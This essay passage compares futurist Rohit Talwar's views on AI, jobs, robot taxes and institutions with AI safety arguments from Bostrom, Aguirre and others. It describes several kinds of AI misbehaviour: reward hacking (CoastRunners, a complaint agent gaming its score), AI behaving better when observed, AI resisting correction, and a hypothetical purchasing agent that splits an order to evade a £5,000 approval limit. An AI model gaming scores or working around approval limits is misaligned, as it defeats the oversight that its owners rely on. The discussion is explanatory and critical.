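International coordination matters to Talwar for two reasons. The 2018 piece warns that ethics may not be "a prime consideration" while countries race to become AI superpowers. Energy Voice's version of the robot-tax article adds that without global agreements, countries may compete harder to attract multinationals with low taxes. Andrus Ansip, then a European commissioner, rejected a robot tax on similar grounds. Bogenschneider, a tax scholar, disputes the assumption that capital always flees higher taxes. The assumption does seem too strong, because although software that answers calls can run anywhere, a warehouse robot has to be near the customers. Talwar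 and his colleagues propose joint trials of basic income, but no treaty, international body or minimum tax rate.

### Institutions that may have to break

All these measures need working governments, but Talwar argued in the 2022 interview that governments are among the systems that no longer work. Countries built much of their health care, education, government and financial regulation between the late 1940s and the early 1980s, he said, and these systems are now "running out". More people want a say in them, and technology firms feel free to ignore their rules. His main evidence was the pandemic, which he said had shown that health systems were broken whether patients paid or not, and that governments had ignored the plans they made in earlier exercises.

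Talwar's reaction to the crises of 2022 was "thank god it's happening". He argued that old systems have to reach breaking point because nobody is willing to dismantle them while they still function. Building replacements might then take 10 to 50 years, in his view. He thought new ideas would keep failing inside institutions that still run on old assumptions.

Some of his evidence supports the opposite view. Later in the interview he praised the speed of the Covid vaccines and the 750,000 people who volunteered to help in Britain. Britain delivered those vaccines largely through the National Health Service, which dates from 1948. An old institution can evidently prepare badly for a crisis but respond well to it, which is a reason to repair it.

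The argument also fits poorly with his call for early action. If the replacements arrive between 2032 and 2072, someone has to write the rules on AI until then. Talwar puts his hopes in "social catalysts", often people in their twenties who get round obstacles that officials consider fixed. One, for example, brings doctors, nurses and health commissioners together to buy a useful technology that fits none of their budgets. Such people can do a lot of good, but they cannot levy a tax or ban a product. His own robot-tax proposal relies on PAYE, the system through which British employers have collected income tax since 1944.

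He had already described what a breakdown might look like in "Wild Frontiers", the bleakest of his four futures. In it, some countries let children leave school at 11, health care goes only to people in full-time work with 20 working years ahead of them, and poor areas lose water and policing. Nobody in that future is building a better system. His 2022 argument depends on a collapse producing reform instead, but he gave no reason to expect that. It would be safer to keep the old institutions running while testing replacements on a small scale, much as he tells firms to experiment before they commit.

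### The law in late 2026

So far, the old institutions have been writing the rules. The European Union, whose institutions go back to the 1950s, has gone furthest with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans some uses, including most software that reads employees' emotions at work. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. For high-risk uses such as hiring, developers must check their data for bias and allow for human oversight, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act is more specific than Talwar on bias and transparency, but it leaves AI in private ownership and does nothing for people who lose their jobs.

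Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states and cities have written much of the country's AI law. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Neither the EU nor the US federal government has adopted a robot tax or a basic income. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in February 2017, eight months before Talwar and his colleagues' article appeared. US tax law has since moved in the opposite direction, with an act of July 2025 that permanently allows firms to write off the full cost of most new equipment, including robots, in the first year.

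## How his account compares with that of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers, who study how to stop advanced AI from causing severe harm, treat the possibility that people could lose control of AI as a central problem. Talwar seldom discusses it, though it is part of the reason European law requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks.

### What he has said about extreme risk

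Talwar seems neither to endorse nor to reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2017, he and Romero mentioned the "effective end of life on the planet" only as something other people feared, though they noted that warnings were growing.

Their view that it was too early to know was reasonable then, but it gives no guidance on what to do. Uncertainty about AI's risks is a reason to investigate them, just as an engineer who isn't sure that a dam will hold has a reason to inspect it. In its publicity for the book, Fast Future complained about "alarmist" thinking, and a reader who accepts that complaint might stop listening to the safety researchers who want to investigate.

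One chapter of the book is titled "Living with the Enemy – Staying Human in the Era of Superintelligent Machines". "Enemy" may be a joke, but "staying human" assumes that people will still be around, so the worry in the title is about losing human qualities rather than dying. Little else can be concluded from the title alone.

Talwar's later remarks are more hopeful. In an interview with Silicon Luxembourg about a year after ChatGPT's launch, he defined AGI as AI at least as smart as humans in every regard. This is much stricter than the definition in the summary of his Turku keynote, and it leaves little difference between AGI and superintelligence. He then immediately told leaders to learn faster, experiment more and show that they are "digital assets not legacy liabilities". He did not mention any danger from such a system.

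At the Moscow summit in September 2026, he described three stages of AI. According to Псковская Лента Новостей, the first is today's AI, which writes and makes images well but cannot drive a car. He presumably meant that a chatbot cannot, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. The second can do every human task in parallel and improves continuously. The third is superintelligence, which will be smarter than humans. The article lists the stages under a heading about what will change by 2035 but gives no year for any of them.

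Talwar hoped that superintelligence would create new areas of the economy and solve some of humanity's biggest problems. He pointed out that half the world's people earn less than $7 a day while about half of all food is wasted. These are odd examples, because a world that wastes that much food lacks ways to share it, and more intelligence may not help with that. The published account contains no warning about superintelligence, though Sber's press office may have left one out.

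Talwar belongs to a network that has taken the danger of AGI seriously. Speakers Associates describes him as co-chair of the UK branch of the Millennium Project, a global group of futurists, and the Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) lists him among many others. The group's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) opens with a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that building AGI before working out how to govern it would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization". Membership doesn't show that Talwar agrees with Russell. But being a futurist doesn't prevent him from taking a position, since his fellow co-chair, David Wood, has written about the subject directly. Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), on the blog dw2, compares policies that differ in how many organisations worldwide could legally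 develop superintelligence.

### The alignment argument

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The argument that it could go badly wrong has four steps:

1. Developers train a system by adjusting it to raise a score, and the score is only a measurable stand-in for what people want.
2. A capable system finds ways to raise the score without giving people what they wanted.
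3. People fail to notice, or notice and fail to correct it.
4. The more the system can do, the more harm results.

For example, a developer might count a customer complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write back within a week. One version of its agent solves 800 of 1,000 complaints, and the other 200 customers write back. A second version solves only 700, but its replies are so exhausting that 200 of the other 300 customers give up. The second version scores 900 and the first 800, so training favours the second even though it solves fewer complaints, and the manager is pleased to see the score rise.

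Here the third step is easy to prevent, because someone can phone 50 customers and ask. Prevention gets harder when the work is beyond the people checking it, or when the system behaves better under observation. Developers also can't determine the system's aims by inspecting its internal workings. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes a neural network as an enormous set of numbers, adjusted little by little in training, that nobody can interpret well. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar point in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), which covers AI that developers have "grown" rather than "crafted" and the alien drives that training might produce.

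The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known attempt to explain how AI could go from annoying customers to killing everybody. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, published in *Futures*, a journal of Talwar's profession, and found it persuasive on the danger but weak on policy.

Bostrom relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A person as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together they suggest that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligence kind, and that it would have reasons to resist correction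 whatever its goals. Brundage quotes an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI ordered to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Bostrom also thinks that the change could be fast. He expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of this work itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. For example, a system might start with an ability of 100 and each year gain its current ability divided by its recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays at 1, ability doubles every year and reaches 102,400 after ten years. If recalcitrance starts at 1 but rises in proportion to ability,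 the system gains 100 points a year and reaches only 1,100 after ten years.

Much therefore depends on the fraction's denominator, which nobody knows how to measure. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected in 2015 that growing complexity might stall progress in AI. Ten years later, Aguirre counts him among those warning about smarter-than-human AI. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get ahead of the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities that can't all be improved in one place. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the numerator too, having found little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress much faster.

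Talwar's second stage, AI that does every human task and continuously improves, is close to Bostrom's crossover point. Bostrom thinks people may run out of time to fix mistakes at that point, whereas Talwar, at least in the published account, goes on to discuss solving poverty. The alignment argument doesn't require a sudden intelligence explosion, though, because its four steps could also happen over decades, which would give people more chances to notice what was happening.

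### From a warning to concrete limits

Brundage complained that Bostrom offered little concrete advice. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which technologies these were or how to change their pace. Much of Talwar's advice to governments has the same weakness.

Aguirre is much more specific. He is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that has all three at or above top human level. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, such as a brilliant system that works only on medicine or an assistant that acts only under supervision.

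He proposes four measures. Governments would require companies to account for the computing power they use, and put hard caps on the amount used to train and run AI. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Regulation would get stricter as risk increased, and the riskiest systems would need guarantees of safety before anyone developed them.

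Computing power is practical to limit because officials can count it. A developer that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, uses about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under a cap of half that, it would have to use half the chips or stop after 50 days. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments would know where to start. But better methods produce more capable AI with the same computing power, so a cap that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later.

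### Four points of comparison

| Question | Talwar | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | Leaders who automate for short-term gain, and governments that prepare too late | Systems whose aims differ from people's, and the race to build them |
| Who must act? | Business leaders and governments in general | AI developers, and governments able to restrict them |
| By what means? | Experiments, retraining, taxes, basic income | Alignment research, testing, caps on computing power, liability |
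| What would count against the account? | Firms and countries that prepared doing no better than those that did not | More capable systems needing less correction, even where cheating pays and nobody is watching |

Talwar names no evidence that would change his mind, so his entry in the last row follows from his claim that choices matter. Testing that claim would take years of comparing similar firms or countries, and he has not proposed this. His scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they can't turn out wrong the way a forecast can.

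The safety argument is easier to test in parts. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares each step of the argument, from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, with events from 2023 to 2025. He criticises two 2025 works that, in his reading, present humanity's destruction or obsolescence within a decade as almost certain. He is right to ask for evidence at each step, and near-certainty is hard to defend when even the difficulty of improving AI is unknown.

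But the lack of an intelligence explosion up to 2025 is weaker evidence about systems that did not exist then. Brundage had already objected to articles that dismissed Bostrom by listing what AI could not yet do, because Bostrom's point was that keeping highly intelligent AI safe is hard enough to justify research now, even if such AI is decades away. If AI does more and more AI research over the coming years without an explosion, that will be better evidence against one. Some forecasts can also be checked soon. Aguirre cited forecasters who in early 2025 gave AGI, by some definition, a 25 per cent chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50 per cent chance within two to five.

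### A careful firm and an agent that works around a limit

A hypothetical builders' merchant follows all of Talwar's advice. The chief executive leads the project, everybody learns how AI works, and nobody loses a job. The firm also gives a named manager the power to stop its AI purchasing agent, which needs approval for any order above £5,000. One Friday, while the manager is away, a branch needs £12,000 of timber. The agent places three orders of £4,000, none of which needs approval.

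The agent split the order because its developer had trained it to finish tasks, not because anyone at the firm was greedy or short-sighted. Talwar's advice deals with the people around a system, but this fault lies in what the system learned to aim at before the firm bought it. The firm could make its payment software add up each supplier's orders over a week, but the agent might then split the order among three suppliers. A safety researcher would want an agent that understands what the limit is for and stops rather than working around it.

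AI developers have seen similar faults in their own work. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has published a list of dozens of such cases. AI agents can surprise even specialists, so a purchasing agent can also surprise a builders' merchant, however good the merchant's training courses are. The cases are good evidence for the second step of the alignment argument, but much weaker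 evidence that anything catastrophic will follow.

Talwar's advice would still limit the damage. A firm that first tries out an agent with a small budget learns about order-splitting from £12,000 of timber rather than a £12m contract. In Moscow he asked who is responsible when an agent goes wrong, which is also the right question here. Aguirre's strict liability would partly answer it by making developers pay, but he reserves it for the most dangerous systems, and a purchasing agent probably isn't one.

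### An obedient agent and four rich owners

Four siblings own the company that delivers nearly all of a country's parcels. They replace 20,000 workers, who each earn £30,000 a year, with AI agents and robots that cost £200m a year. The agents obey every instruction and break no law. The company saves £600m a year in wages. It keeps its prices the same because it has no serious rival. The siblings are £400m a year better off before tax.

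The agents do what their users intend, so alignment has succeeded completely by the definition above. That may even make matters worse, because human managers sometimes refuse, leak or delay orders, and an owner with perfectly obedient agents has less to fear from this.

Talwar's account is more useful here because he asks who gets the money. A robot tax also works best in this case, because there is no competition to erode the extra profit and the state can tax it. Corporation tax at 25 per cent takes £100m, and a robot tax of another 20 per cent takes £80m. That would give each dismissed worker £9,000 a year, and the siblings would still have £220m. The difficulty is political, as Talwar recognises when he writes about large companies blocking reform. Owners this rich can spend a great deal on preventing the tax.

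Many people who worry about alignment know that solving it would not be enough. Aguirre writes that many of the risks would remain, including the concentration of power in a few giant companies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds problems that neither retraining nor obedient machines would settle, such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space.

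### Where they agree, and what each could answer

Talwar and the AI safety researchers both deny that the future is fixed. Fast Future wrote that "the future is what we create" in an article on smart cities that the Lifeboat Foundation republished. Aguirre says much the same about superhuman AI, which he thinks humanity can decide not to build. Forethought, like Talwar, wants society to prepare in advance. Brundage thought that governing AI more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence arrived, a view close to Talwar's.

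Futurists and safety researchers have also worked together. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which had 230 signatures, called for a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI and for steps towards a UN convention and possibly an agency. According to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the project's director, Jerome Glenn, then chaired an expert panel that included Bengio and Russell for the Assembly's Council of Presidents. Talwar's own proposals do not include the kind of international body the letter called for.

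Talwar's best answer to the safety researchers is that AI developers are firms too, and their leaders decide whether to train a larger model, release it before the tests are finished, or race a competitor. Aguirre himself blames economic incentives for the race, and says that the main thing missing is the political and social will to stop it. That will has to come from voters, officials and executives rather than from technical work, and Talwar has spent decades talking to executives. He could add that preparing for unemployment is worthwhile even if the worst fears are wrong.

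The safety researchers can answer that even a good leader can't order a trustworthy system if nobody knows how to build one, and may not be able to tell whether a supplier has succeeded. Against Talwar's faith in experiments, they can argue that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and have time to respond. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to leave no time for "slow trial and error". A firm can recover from a bad purchasing agent, but if Bostrom is right, people would not get a second try after building a superintelligence with the wrong goals.
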